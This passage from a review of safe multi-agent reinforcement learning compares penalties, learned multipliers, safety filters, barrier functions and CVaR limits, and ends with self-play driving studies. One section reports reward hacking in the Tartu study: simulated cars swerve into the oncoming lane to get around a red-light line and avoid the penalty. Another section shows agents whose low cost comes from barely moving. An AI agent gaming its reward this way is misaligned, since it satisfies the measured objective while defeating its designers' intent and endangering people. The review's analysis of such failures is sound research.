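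In a navigation task, four agents had to pass through gaps between obstacles while staying within communication range of one another. SafeDiSTL reached the goal while staying connected in 43.9% of episodes, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. The constraint was communication range, so collisions did not count as violations.

The third task involved six agents that controlled how quickly traffic entered a city centre. MAPPO completed the most trips but overloaded the centre. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian nearly eliminated the overload but completed only 48% and 43% as many trips as MAPPO. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many and overloaded the centre for 0.3% as long. The simpler version with equal blame completed 79% as many, with overload for 0.5% as long, so working out who was to blame brought no clear benefit in traffic. When this simpler version used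 another standard method for adjusting the multiplier λ, the limit had no effect, and both trips and overload matched MAPPO's. A constraint written into the objective can therefore fail completely because of how λ is adjusted.

SafeDiSTL also ignores the direction of a robot's influence. A robot pushing the package away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one pushing it closer, if their effects on the clearance are equally large. The method needs a simulator through which it can calculate these effects, and that calculation is difficult when objects touch and slide.

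### Robots that look safe because they barely move

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) presents CA-MAMBA, an algorithm meant to reduce the amount of real practice that constrained agents need. CA-MAMBA learns a world model, a simulator built from past experience, and trains mostly on episodes that the model generates. Shmueli and Shperberg compared it with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on three of the speed-limit tasks, with a limit of 25.

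After a million steps of practice, the two older algorithms had average costs between 0 and 0.3, while CA-MAMBA's were between 0.5 and 17.4. Shmueli and Shperberg explain that the older algorithms had lower costs because they had not yet learned to move. CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward. With ten times as much practice, MACPO's cost on one of the Ant tasks rose from 0.3 to 23.6, just under the limit, as its reward more than tripled.

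Stopping the evaluation at a million steps would have made the constraint appear responsible for a low cost that was really due to the agents' lack of skill. The package task presents the same problem in another form. A low reported cost is hard to interpret without a measure of how much of the task the agents completed.

The same study contains the most direct comparison between a learned multiplier and a fixed penalty. In a battle from the video game StarCraft, eight allied units fight eight enemies. Each lost unit costs 1, and if the enemies survive until time runs out, the surviving allies generally count as lost too. The limit is zero. Over three runs per setting, the results after 100,000 steps were:

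| Price on cost | Average cost, out of 8 | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

None of the settings met the limit. A fixed penalty weight of 1 did at least as well as the learned weight, though the difference is small given only three runs. With a fixed weight of 5, the units avoided the fight until time ran out, much as the simulated cars learned to stand still under large penalties.

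HalfCheetah gave a similar result. With a strict limit of 5, the learned multiplier rose too slowly, and average harm ended at 3.6 times the limit. A multiplier fixed at 1 met the limit in all six runs and earned about the same reward. Increasing the learned multiplier's step size tenfold also met the limit, but with 25% less reward. With the looser limit of 25, the learned multiplier worked better, because the fixed one made the robot slower than necessary.

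This is good evidence for the defenders of penalties, but it supports penalties that adapt to the size of the other rewards more than the hand-set penalties in the driving papers. CA-MAMBA rescales its estimates of reward and cost so that both vary by the same amount, and a weight of 1 on cost then makes them count equally. If a warehouse raised the reward for a delivery from 10 to 50, the rescaling would largely compensate, but a raw collision penalty would stay the same. The experiment also covers only one battle and one robot.

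### What an average allows

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) object that most current algorithms limit only the discounted total of costs and do not assure safety at all times. The objection applies even if an algorithm meets its limit perfectly.

A robot can meet the average limit of 25 speeding steps per episode by speeding for 25 steps in every episode, or by not speeding at all in 39 episodes and speeding for all 1,000 steps in the fortieth. Nothing in the algorithm favors either pattern. If a designer scores the harm of a scrape as 1 and the harm of a warehouse fire as 1,000, then an average limit of 1 per episode permits a scrape in every episode or a fire once in a thousand episodes.

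Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start, so an agent could collide once late in every episode and stay well under a limit of 0.2. Undiscounted totals easily fix this part of the problem, and both SafeDiSTL and CA-MAMBA's multiplier use them.

The published averages can hide violations in the same way. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tests, CA-MAMBA's agents acted without exchanging messages, and the average cost over three runs was 19.4, below the limit of 25. But the standard deviation was 30.3, which is possible only if at least one run had a cost above 50. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit if the multiplier grows slowly enough, but they note that this doesn't bound the number of episodes that violate it.

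Setting the limit to zero would avoid the problem, because costs can't be negative and an average of exactly zero means that harm has no chance of occurring. But that limit is hard to reach and hard to verify. In StarCraft, only MAPPO-Lagrangian reached it, on one map out of twelve. Gu and colleagues' settings specify 32 episodes per evaluation, and an agent that fails in one episode out of a hundred would still complete all 32 without a failure about 72% of the time. Checking for rare disasters would require an enormous number of episodes, for the reasons given in the theory section. Some researchers have therefore stopped limiting the average and instead check every step or train against the worst outcomes.

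## Experiments with limits at every step: safety filters, barrier functions and worst-case measures

In simulations, strict limits that apply at every step have prevented most collisions, but mainly where the designers knew how the machines move and every machine followed the same rule. Machines under strict limits also tend to get stuck.

### A learned driver and an unlearned planner

Because rare accidents are hard to learn from, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed keeping safety out of the learning. In their design, a neural network learns what they call desires: how fast to drive, where to be on the road and how to treat each nearby car. A planner, which does not learn, then searches for a path that fits these desires without breaking any safety rule.

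Their example is a double merge, where cars arrive from the left and the right and some on each side have to cross to the other. A car that waits too long for a gap ends up on the wrong side. Suppose a car in lane 2 needs to reach lane 3, where another car is coming up:

1. The network chooses a speed and a position: 3 to complete the lane change, 2.5 to push in by driving on the lane marking, or 2 to wait. It also labels each nearby car "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping clear of that car's path.
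2. The planner predicts the other cars' paths and calculates a cost for each path its own car could take. Giving way means reaching the point where two paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other car. If the other car gets there in 0.3 seconds and the planner's own car in 0.5, the path is 0.3 seconds short and has a cost of 0.3.
3. The planner adds costs for missing the desired speed and position.
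4. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time, and takes the cheapest of the rest.

The desires are only preferences, so if the network wrongly chooses "take way", the planner should still reject every path that would hit the other car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human drivers and then used self-play. They split the simulated cars into two groups and trained one while the other's policy stayed fixed, swapping roles over ten rounds. They call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. They did not compare the design with other methods. The result shows that the design can handle a difficult merge, but not how much it reduces collisions.

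The planned paths also covered only one second, while a car travelling at the example's 16 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. A path can therefore be clear for its whole length and still leave the car unable to avoid a collision just afterwards.

*High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) closes this gap for a car joining another road. Every plan must end with the car able to stop safely. The planner assumes near-worst behaviour from others, with the next car behind the merging area accelerating at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s and the one ahead braking to a standstill. The merging car may go only if it can clear the area half a second before the car behind could arrive. Otherwise it must be able to stop short of the area.

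This caution reduces the time the merging car has to get through. A car 30 metres away, travelling at a constant 10 m/s, will arrive in 3 seconds, which leaves the merging car 2.5 seconds. Under the worst-case assumption it could arrive in 2.2 seconds, which leaves 1.7 seconds. The assumption can still fail, because a speeding driver at 20 m/s would cover the distance in 1.5 seconds.

The learned part of this system chooses only how to approach while giving way. It can keep its speed up in case the other driver opens a gap, slow down gently, or hold its speed until the situation is clearer. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for harsh changes in acceleration, and includes no penalty for collisions. Kamran and colleagues report that all manoeuvres in their simulations were collision-free, and that the learned choices made driving faster and more comfortable. An agent can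 be safe with a reward that ignores crashes, as long as another component prevents them.

### Two robots head-on

A control barrier function is a more general way to impose such a rule. The designer writes a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe, and then requires

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts safe and always meets this condition stays safe.

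Suppose two warehouse robots drive towards each other in an aisle at 1 m/s each. Each can brake at up to 1 m/s², and they should never be less than half a metre apart. If both brake fully, they cover v²/4 metres between them before stopping, where v is the speed at which the gap closes. A suitable function is therefore

h = gap − 0.5 − v²/4.

At first v is 2 m/s, so the robots need one metre to stop. Without braking, h falls by 2 metres per second. With κ = 1 per second, the condition requires the following at full speed:

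| Gap | h | Fastest allowed fall in h | Combined braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m/s | none |
| 3.5 m | 2 m | 2 m/s | none |
| 2.5 m | 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0 | 2 m/s² (both brake fully) |

A safety filter based on this condition does not change the actions the robots' learned policies propose until the gap is 3.5 metres. From then on, it replaces each proposed action with the closest one that meets the condition. The robots therefore start to slow down at 3.5 metres and never reach the last two rows at full speed.

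The calculation holds only if both robots brake. Suppose the gap is 1.5 metres and only the eastbound robot brakes. It moves half a metre in the second it takes to stop, while the westbound robot moves a full metre and hits it just as it stops. Braking earlier would not help in a narrow aisle, because the westbound robot would still hit the eastbound one after it had stopped. A filter can guarantee safety between two manufacturers' robots only if each manufacturer can rely on how the other's robots will behave.

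Even when both robots follow the rule, the filter prevents a collision but leaves them in a deadlock. They end up nearly stationary, half a metre apart and facing each other, and neither can deliver its shelf unless one backs out.

### Safe but stuck

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this problem learning can solve. Its filter uses the same allowance for braking distance as the aisle example. The filter treats the remaining safety margin as an extra variable and removes the part of each proposed action that would use up the margin. This takes one formula per step, whereas a standard barrier filter solves a small optimisation problem. Training took about 9 hours instead of 137.

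Every eight steps, a learned policy above the filter gives each agent a nearby point to head for. Guo and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones in which agents steered straight for their goals, one with the filter and one without. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole episode, followed by the percentage that also reached their goals.

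| Simulated task | No filter | Filter | Filter and learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over several goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach an assigned goal | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Reach an assigned goal, steering like a bicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Fly drones with simplified dynamics | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

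The filter alone prevented most violations, but many agents got stuck or took poor routes. In the bicycle task, the filter lowered the share of agents that arrived safely. The learned policy fixed most of the stalling and poor routing in two of the four tasks but helped much less in the other two. Multi-agent learning therefore remains useful when a filter handles safety, because the agents still need a way to decide where each one goes.

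Guo and colleagues also trained agents with penalties, and tested that alternative more fairly than many earlier studies did. They tried three fixed penalty weights, from 0.02 to 0.5, and one that rose during training, as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian with several step sizes. They report that their system was safer and more successful than all of these across the six tasks. It also stayed close to 100% safe from the start of training, when the other agents were still colliding. After training with three agents, it remained safe in tests with many more, up to 21 in some cases, while the other methods became much less safe.

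This is good evidence for the filter, but the methods differed in more than whether they used a limit or a penalty. The filter already contained the agents' equations of motion and a formula for braking distance, whereas the other methods had to learn how to avoid collisions from experience. Penalty weights above 0.5 might also have done better.

The filter's guarantee requires that all agents start safe and use the same filter, that each knows the positions and velocities of its neighbours, and that the motors can carry out suitable actions. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to differences between the program and the theory. The program acts in discrete steps, considers only the three nearest neighbours or obstacles, and estimates their states from limited observations. A robot moving in two dimensions can also satisfy at most two active limits exactly, so if three others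 hem it in, the formula returns a compromise.

In the first task, a safe share of 99.83% means about one agent in 590 broke the limit during an episode of 128 steps. That rate is low for a simulated benchmark but far too high for cars.

### When no action is safe

A filter that allows only safe actions cannot return an action when no safe one exists. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with three simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. They trained a filter on random practice runs to predict how each action changes the distances between agents. The filter then searched for the joint action closest to the agents' own choices that kept all the distances large enough.

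In ordinary conditions the filter prevented every collision. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder by starting some episodes in unsafe positions and by disturbing the agents' movements at random. The strict filter could not correct the agents when no action satisfied all the limits, which happened at least once in 20.9% of episodes in the test with unsafe starts and 56.7% in the test with disturbances.

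They therefore tried soft limits. The filter could exceed a limit by some amount ε, but it paid a penalty of 1,000 times ε for doing so. If the penalty is large enough, this gives the same answer as the strict filter whenever a safe action exists. Otherwise it finds an action that breaks the limits by as little as possible. These are the average numbers of collisions over 8,000 training episodes:

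| Method | Unsafe starts | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty in the reward only | 174,267 | 194,844 |
| Penalty and strict filter | 27,210 | 112,190 |
| Penalty and soft filter | 3,977 | 3,899 |

The soft filter prevented about 98% of the collisions in both cases, though its agents still had about 41 collisions per 100 test episodes under disturbances. They earned less reward than the other agents after unsafe starts, but not under disturbances.

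All three methods penalised collisions in the reward, so this experiment directly measures what a filter adds to a penalty. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward penalty, and a larger one might have narrowed the difference. The soft filter also uses a penalty, but a very large weight causes less trouble there than in a reward, because the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step and doesn't have to estimate the effect of rare crashes from noisy returns.

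### Learning which states are still safe

If the robots in the aisle are 0.8 metres apart, closing at 2 m/s, and need a metre to stop, they will collide. A limit that only forbids contact would still class this state as safe, because they haven't touched yet. Li and Azizan therefore train agents to stay within the set of states from which they can remain safe indefinitely, known as a controlled invariant set.

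Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy is trained to keep the team as far as possible from any violation, regardless of reward. The task policy is trained to earn reward but may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep everyone safe. Outside the safe set, the task policy copies the safety policy, since pursuing reward there makes little sense.

One agent's safe options depend on what the others do. Suppose the two robots' combined braking must be at least 1 m/s². If the eastbound robot brakes at 0.2 m/s², the westbound one must brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. The agents update their policies in turn, and each must leave the next at least one safe action. Updating in turn also takes much less computation than searching all joint actions. For five robots with six actions each, it means checking 30 options per state instead of 7,776.

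The disadvantage is that the agents may miss safe states they could reach only by changing their policies together. If two robots can avoid a collision only by both braking, neither may learn to brake, because braking alone makes no difference. Li and Azizan prove that their method reaches a point where no agent can do better on its own without breaking the limit, but not that it finds the best joint policy or the largest safe set.

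The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. For more realistic tasks, Li and Azizan approximate the method with neural networks and enforce the limit with learned multipliers, so the strict guarantee no longer holds. They tested this version on six tasks in which agents control parts of a simulated walking or running robot. It achieved much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. Two algorithms that optimize only for return heavily violated the limits.

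In two of the tasks, the running robot first learned to exceed its speed limit and only later to stay within it. A method that learns the safe set therefore requires some unsafe practice, unlike a filter that starts with the right equations. As in the earlier MACPO experiments, the agents were joints of one body, not separate machines.

### The best performance without a violation

The epigraph form lets designers require zero violations without choosing a penalty weight. Suppose a team has three policies to choose from. The cost measures poor task performance, such as distance from the target, and a positive violation means that the team broke the safety limit at its worst moment.

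| Policy | Task cost | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0.2 |
| Careful | 5 | −0.1 |
| Very slow | 8 | −0.5 |

The method introduces a budget z for the task cost. It scores each policy by whichever is larger, the worst violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. The best available score is

V(z) = min over policies of max{worst violation, task cost − z}.

If V(z) is zero or less, some policy is safe and within the budget z. At z = 4, the policies score 0.2, 1 and 4, so none qualifies. At z = 5, the careful policy scores 0 and qualifies. The smallest budget that works is therefore 5, which leads to the careful policy. A designer who instead penalized the worst violation would need a weight above 10 to get the same choice.

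*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents that act at irregular intervals. Earlier versions trained on random values of z and searched for the right one whenever the agents acted. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the smallest workable z from the learned estimates during training, which makes learning steadier and removes the need to search when the agents act.

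Wang and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks with two or three agents and on simulated robots that had to avoid walls. They compared it with MACPO, two Lagrangian methods, an earlier epigraph method and a barrier function. They report that their method had nearly the lowest task cost and the fewest violations in every scenario. The barrier function kept violations reasonably low but was too cautious, and errors in the learned function could also distort the boundary of the safe set.

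However, when Wang and colleagues raised z above the calculated value in two of the tasks, violations fell further and task cost rose, so some violations must have remained at the calculated value. Their standard test counts violations over 100 episodes, so even a result of zero violations would rule out only violation rates above about 3%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the epigraph form with a collision penalty on two masses attached to springs, a problem whose correct answer they could calculate. The epigraph version matched it closely. The penalty version's estimates were so far off that the team had to divide them by 20 to show them on the same chart, and its actions were unstable. This is a weakness of penalties in this kind of algorithm, which trains networks to satisfy a differential equation and has trouble with sudden jumps in value. The result doesn't show that penalties fail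 in ordinary MARL, which does not solve such an equation.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

Designers can't rule out some accidents completely, but they can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. If α is 1%, CVaR is the average over the worst 1% of episodes, and if α is 100%, it is the ordinary average.

In the earlier example, one scrape per episode (cost 1) and one warehouse fire per thousand episodes (cost 1,000) both averaged a cost of 1 per episode. At α = 1%, the CVaR of the scrapes is still 1. The CVaR of the fires is 100, because the worst ten episodes in a thousand include one fire. A CVaR limit of 10 would allow the scrapes but not the fires.

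This limit would still allow one fire in 10,000 episodes. An average limit of 0.1 would allow fires equally often, but it would also forbid more than one scrape in ten episodes. CVaR lets designers be strict about disasters without being equally strict about minor damage. But it doesn't make disasters easier to learn from, because at α = 1% only one episode in a hundred contributes to the estimate, and a fire that never occurs in training has no effect on it.

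Li and Azizan mention algorithms by Chow and colleagues that limit CVaR for a single agent. With several agents, the designer must also decide whose cost to measure. Suppose each of 100 robots fails on one day in a thousand, at a cost of 1 per failure. Each robot's CVaR at α = 1% is 0.1, whether the robots fail independently or all together. But the CVaR of the fleet's total cost is about 1.5 if the failures are independent and 10 if shared software makes all the robots fail on the same day. Separate limits on each robot would not account for this difference, which matters for fleets like Waymo's.

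### From simulators to real machines

These multi-agent results all come from simulators, even those from Guo and colleagues' most realistic task, which is based on a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie. Real robots have delays and sensor errors that reduce safety margins. In the aisle example, a 0.2-second delay before braking at a closing speed of 2 m/s would use up 0.4 metres of the half-metre margin.

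Real machines with strict limits have also ended up in danger for reasons that tighter limits would not fix. Skynet's planner did not account for Talos until it was too late, and mine staff in Western Australia misunderstood why two autonomous trucks had stopped.

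## Large-scale self-play: can a collision penalty and enough practice suffice?

To build a safety filter, someone has to write down how the machines move and what counts as safe. Defenders of ordinary training think agents could do without most of this if they had a sensible collision penalty and far more practice against one another. Their best evidence comes from simulated cars that drove millions of kilometres between incidents while sharing the road with copies of themselves. Similar policies crash much more often among unfamiliar drivers.

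### Practising for 9,500 years

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by researchers at Apple, introduced Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. A single neural network controls them all. A full training run simulates 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

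Each agent starts at a random place and has to reach a goal, with up to three waypoints along the way. These are the main parts of its reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 |
| Colliding | −(weight between 0 and 3) − 0.1 × speed in m/s |
| Leaving the road | −(weight between 0 and 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(weight between 0 and 1) |
| Accelerating or changing acceleration too sharply, per step | −(weight between 0 and 0.1) for each violation |

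Smaller terms encourage agents to keep moving, stay near the middle of the lane and avoid reversing. Collisions have no separate cost or limit, so this is return-only optimisation.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every agent and gives them to the policy as an input. An agent with a collision weight near 0 learns to take risks, and one with a weight near 3 learns to drive carefully, although both use the same network. No agent can see another's weights or destination, so careful drivers have to learn to handle reckless ones they can't identify in advance. The simulator also occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard at random moments. After training, engineers can get a cautious driver by choosing cautious weights.

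Most driving is uneventful, and the agents learn little from it. Gigaflow's training algorithm therefore estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and discards the roughly 80% of data in which the difference was close to zero. Liu and Feng's proposal in the theory section has a similar purpose. In a comparison that used a smaller training budget, a policy trained without Gigaflow's filtering levelled off at a much lower benchmark score and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

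### A lenient reward and a careful driver

Gigaflow's collision penalty is far smaller than the penalties in the argument about rare accidents. Even at the maximum weight of 3, an agent that crashes at 10 m/s loses 4 points, as many as it earns for reaching three waypoints and its final goal. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, a car that crashes at that speed after two waypoints scores −2, a parked car scores 0 and a completed trip scores 4. The reward therefore passes the ordering test from the audit of driving rewards. It does badly on the indifference test, because driving with two such crashes for every completed trip scores the same as parking.

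The trained policy nevertheless drives very safely among copies of itself. The researchers tested it with 50 cars on a map, all with weights chosen for safe driving. They removed some of the random disturbances, let the cars make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made each car perceive itself as slightly larger than it was. On average, a car drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, before it hit anything or left the road. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and the simulator also counts contacts too slight to be reported.

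This is strong evidence that a penalty can work without being enormous. It probably works because a car usually gives up very little reward to avoid a crash. Gigaflow discounts rewards by 0.1% per step of 0.3 seconds, so a car that waits for three seconds loses about 1% of its future reward, or 0.04 points if it still has 4 to collect. If the penalty for a crash is 4 points, waiting is better whenever going carries more than about a 1% risk of a crash. A car that often took risks just below that threshold would not last 17.5 years, so the cars must seldom face such a choice, presumably because they can predict one another well enough to find moves that are both quick and safe.

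A car can lose much more reward by waiting at a red light. A one-minute wait takes away about 18% of its future reward, or 0.7 points out of 4, while the penalty for running the light is at most 1 and often less. The researchers therefore capped red lights at ten seconds during training, so that agents with a substantial penalty had no reason to run them. The trained cars also stopped at the longer red lights in benchmarks. This solution needed no larger penalty or constraint, but someone had to notice that the reward lost by waiting could exceed the penalty.

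### What caused the remaining collisions

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* gives no breakdown of the incidents in the 17.5-year test, but it reports that collisions became so rare during development that software bugs, when present, caused most of the remaining ones. Most of the remaining road departures came from gaps between lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors and trained new policies.

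The researchers also examined the policy's collisions in outside benchmarks, where other software controlled the traffic. In nuPlan, which uses recordings from four cities, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or because another road user appeared inside the car. In four, a pedestrian walked into the car, and in two, another driver ran a red light. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers blame the simulated traffic for 55.6% of these, for example when a simulated vehicle swerved into the car. In another 41.7%, the car was already in contact with something when the scene began. They consider only five of the 187 collisions avoidable and the policy's fault.

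Each scene lasts eight seconds, so five avoidable collisions amount to one per 20 hours of driving. In self-play, the average time between incidents of any kind was thousands of times as long. The comparison is rough, because the recorded scenes may be busier than ordinary driving and the data contain errors. Still, the gap suggests that the 17.5-year figure is a poor guide to driving among strangers.

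### Unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this directly with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that varies the traffic around the car under evaluation. It has 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions and 1,000 random ones, all from Waymo's recordings. The team trained policies by self-play for 10¹¹ agent steps, about 320 years of driving. The simpler reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. A more complex one added terms such as comfort and lane position, and weighted collisions six times as heavily.

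In the difficult scenes, policies with the simple reward almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves at any stage of training the researchers checked. The researchers then replaced the copies with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. The at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high, and it did not fall steadily as training continued. The gap was even larger with the complex reward, despite its heavier collision penalty, though the other changes to the reward make it hard to isolate the penalty's effect.

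A policy fully trained with the simple reward caused collisions in 0.5% of the difficult scenes when driving among copies of itself, 4.0% with IDM traffic, and 4.6% with SMART, a model that imitates human drivers. The rate was 21.2% among replays of recorded human traffic, but this probably overstates the danger, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and cannot brake to avoid a collision.

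Gigaflow's random weights are supposed to prevent such overfitting. Distelzweig and colleagues call this approach highly effective, but object that it needs a huge amount of training and that designers still have to choose the range of each weight. Their own policy with random weights did not do much better than the one without. It caused collisions in 3.7% of the difficult scenes with IDM traffic in its normal setting. Cutting its collision weight to a tenth raised the rate only to 4.9%, so the size of the penalty mattered much less than whether the other cars were familiar. Gigaflow's agents practised for about 30 times as much simulated time and also met inattentive and erratic drivers, which may explain its better results.

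### Why copies agree on rules that strangers do not share

In the warehouse aisle, "eastbound goes first" works as well as "westbound goes first", as long as both robots follow the same rule. Suppose two robots with the same rule each gain 1 point on average, and two with different rules each lose C. If a share x of the robots follows the eastbound rule, the two rules are worth

eastbound: x − (1 − x)C  
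westbound: (1 − x) − xC.

The eastbound rule is better whenever x is above one half, whatever the value of C. If one rule becomes slightly more common by chance early in training, every agent has a reason to adopt it. A larger collision penalty strengthens that reason but doesn't affect which rule the agents adopt. A limit on collisions doesn't affect it either, because either rule satisfies the limit once every agent follows it.

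Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, contrast driving with games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and self-play can produce strong play against any opponent. Drivers also have to coordinate, and many ways of driving would earn a reward for arriving safely. A simulated car might even learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if nothing in the reward discourages it. Self-play agents have likewise developed conventions that work poorly with human partners in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the strategy game Diplomacy.

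Sisask et al., at the University of Tartu in Estonia, found what looks like such a convention in driving. They staged 63 encounters between two copies of a policy, one on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the cars changed who gave way in only one encounter, so the copies evidently relied on some other cue that always worked between them. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so the same habit could cause a crash.

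### Half an hour of human driving

A little human driving can steer self-play towards the conventions people use. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate recordings of people driving Waymo's cars. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. During this training, the algorithm minimised

ordinary training loss + 0.075 × KL divergence between the imitator's action probabilities and the new policy's.

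The second term keeps the new policy close to the imitator, so it departs from human habits only where doing so earns enough reward. The imitator didn't have to drive well. One trained on half an hour of recordings completed only 37% of trips without colliding or leaving the road.

The researchers tested the anchored policies on 10,000 new scenes, each nine seconds long. The first three columns of results are for a single car among recorded human traffic, and the last is for copies of the same policy driving together.

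| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Safe, completed trips | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes (about 70 scenes) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes (200 scenes) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours (about 1,200 scenes) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours (12,000 scenes) | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0.0% |

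Half an hour of human recordings cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more recordings helped little more. The collisions also became milder. Without human data, 23% of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the anchored policy. But half an hour of data hardly changed the share of trips that ended safely at the goal, partly because the anchored cars left the road about twice as often.

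The anchored cars also drove more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds per trip, compared with 3.8 for the other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the other cars' higher speed to discounting. Some of the anchored cars' improvement may therefore come from driving more slowly rather than from knowing human conventions better.

Training only among recorded human traffic doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar partners. Policies trained that way caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Anchored policies did well with both, though their at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes.

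### Driving around a red light

Sisask et al. trained their policies on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use one to drive a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. When they ran the policies in the CARLA simulator, they found a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

In the training world, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and an agent lost points for crossing it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane to get around it and entered the junction without a penalty. Sisask et al. reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training world did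 not.

A larger penalty for crossing the line would have made the detour more attractive. A constraint against crossing it would still have permitted the detour, because the car never touches the line. Sisask et al. suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They were surprised that Gigaflow, which to their knowledge modelled traffic lights very similarly, had very few violations. The loophole may therefore matter more on some maps, or in policies with less training.

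The policies also weren't penalized for running stop signs. The Tartu map used the same kind of line for "stop" and "give way", so the researchers treated every line as "give way". They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car didn't need to interact with any other vehicle. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. More training under the same reward would give the cars no incentive to stop at an empty junction.

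### A rule-based driver with a learned backup

Distelzweig and colleagues also tried letting a rule-based planner do most of the driving. Their hybrid uses PDM, the winner of a 2023 planning competition, and works as follows:

1. PDM predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction for four seconds.
2. It generates 15 possible paths along the lane at different speeds and scores them. A path scores zero if it leads to a predicted collision, leaves the road or makes no progress.
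3. If any path scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
4. If none does, the learned policy proposes its eight most likely actions. The system simulates each for one second, scores the results and picks the best.

PDM cannot change lanes, so it often gets stuck when used alone. The learned policy is more assertive but ignores comfort and lane position. Each cell below gives the percentage of difficult scenes with an at-fault collision, then the percentage in which the car reached its goal.

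| Traffic | PDM | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the learned policy | 0.9 / 30.6 | 0.5 / 96.9 | 0.3 / 95.3 |
| IDM | 1.7 / 24.8 | 4.0 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 76.7 |
| SMART | 1.0 / 31.2 | 4.6 / 81.5 | 2.3 / 84.0 |
| Mixture of driving styles | 5.8 / 13.1 | 5.0 / 73.3 | 2.6 / 65.0 |
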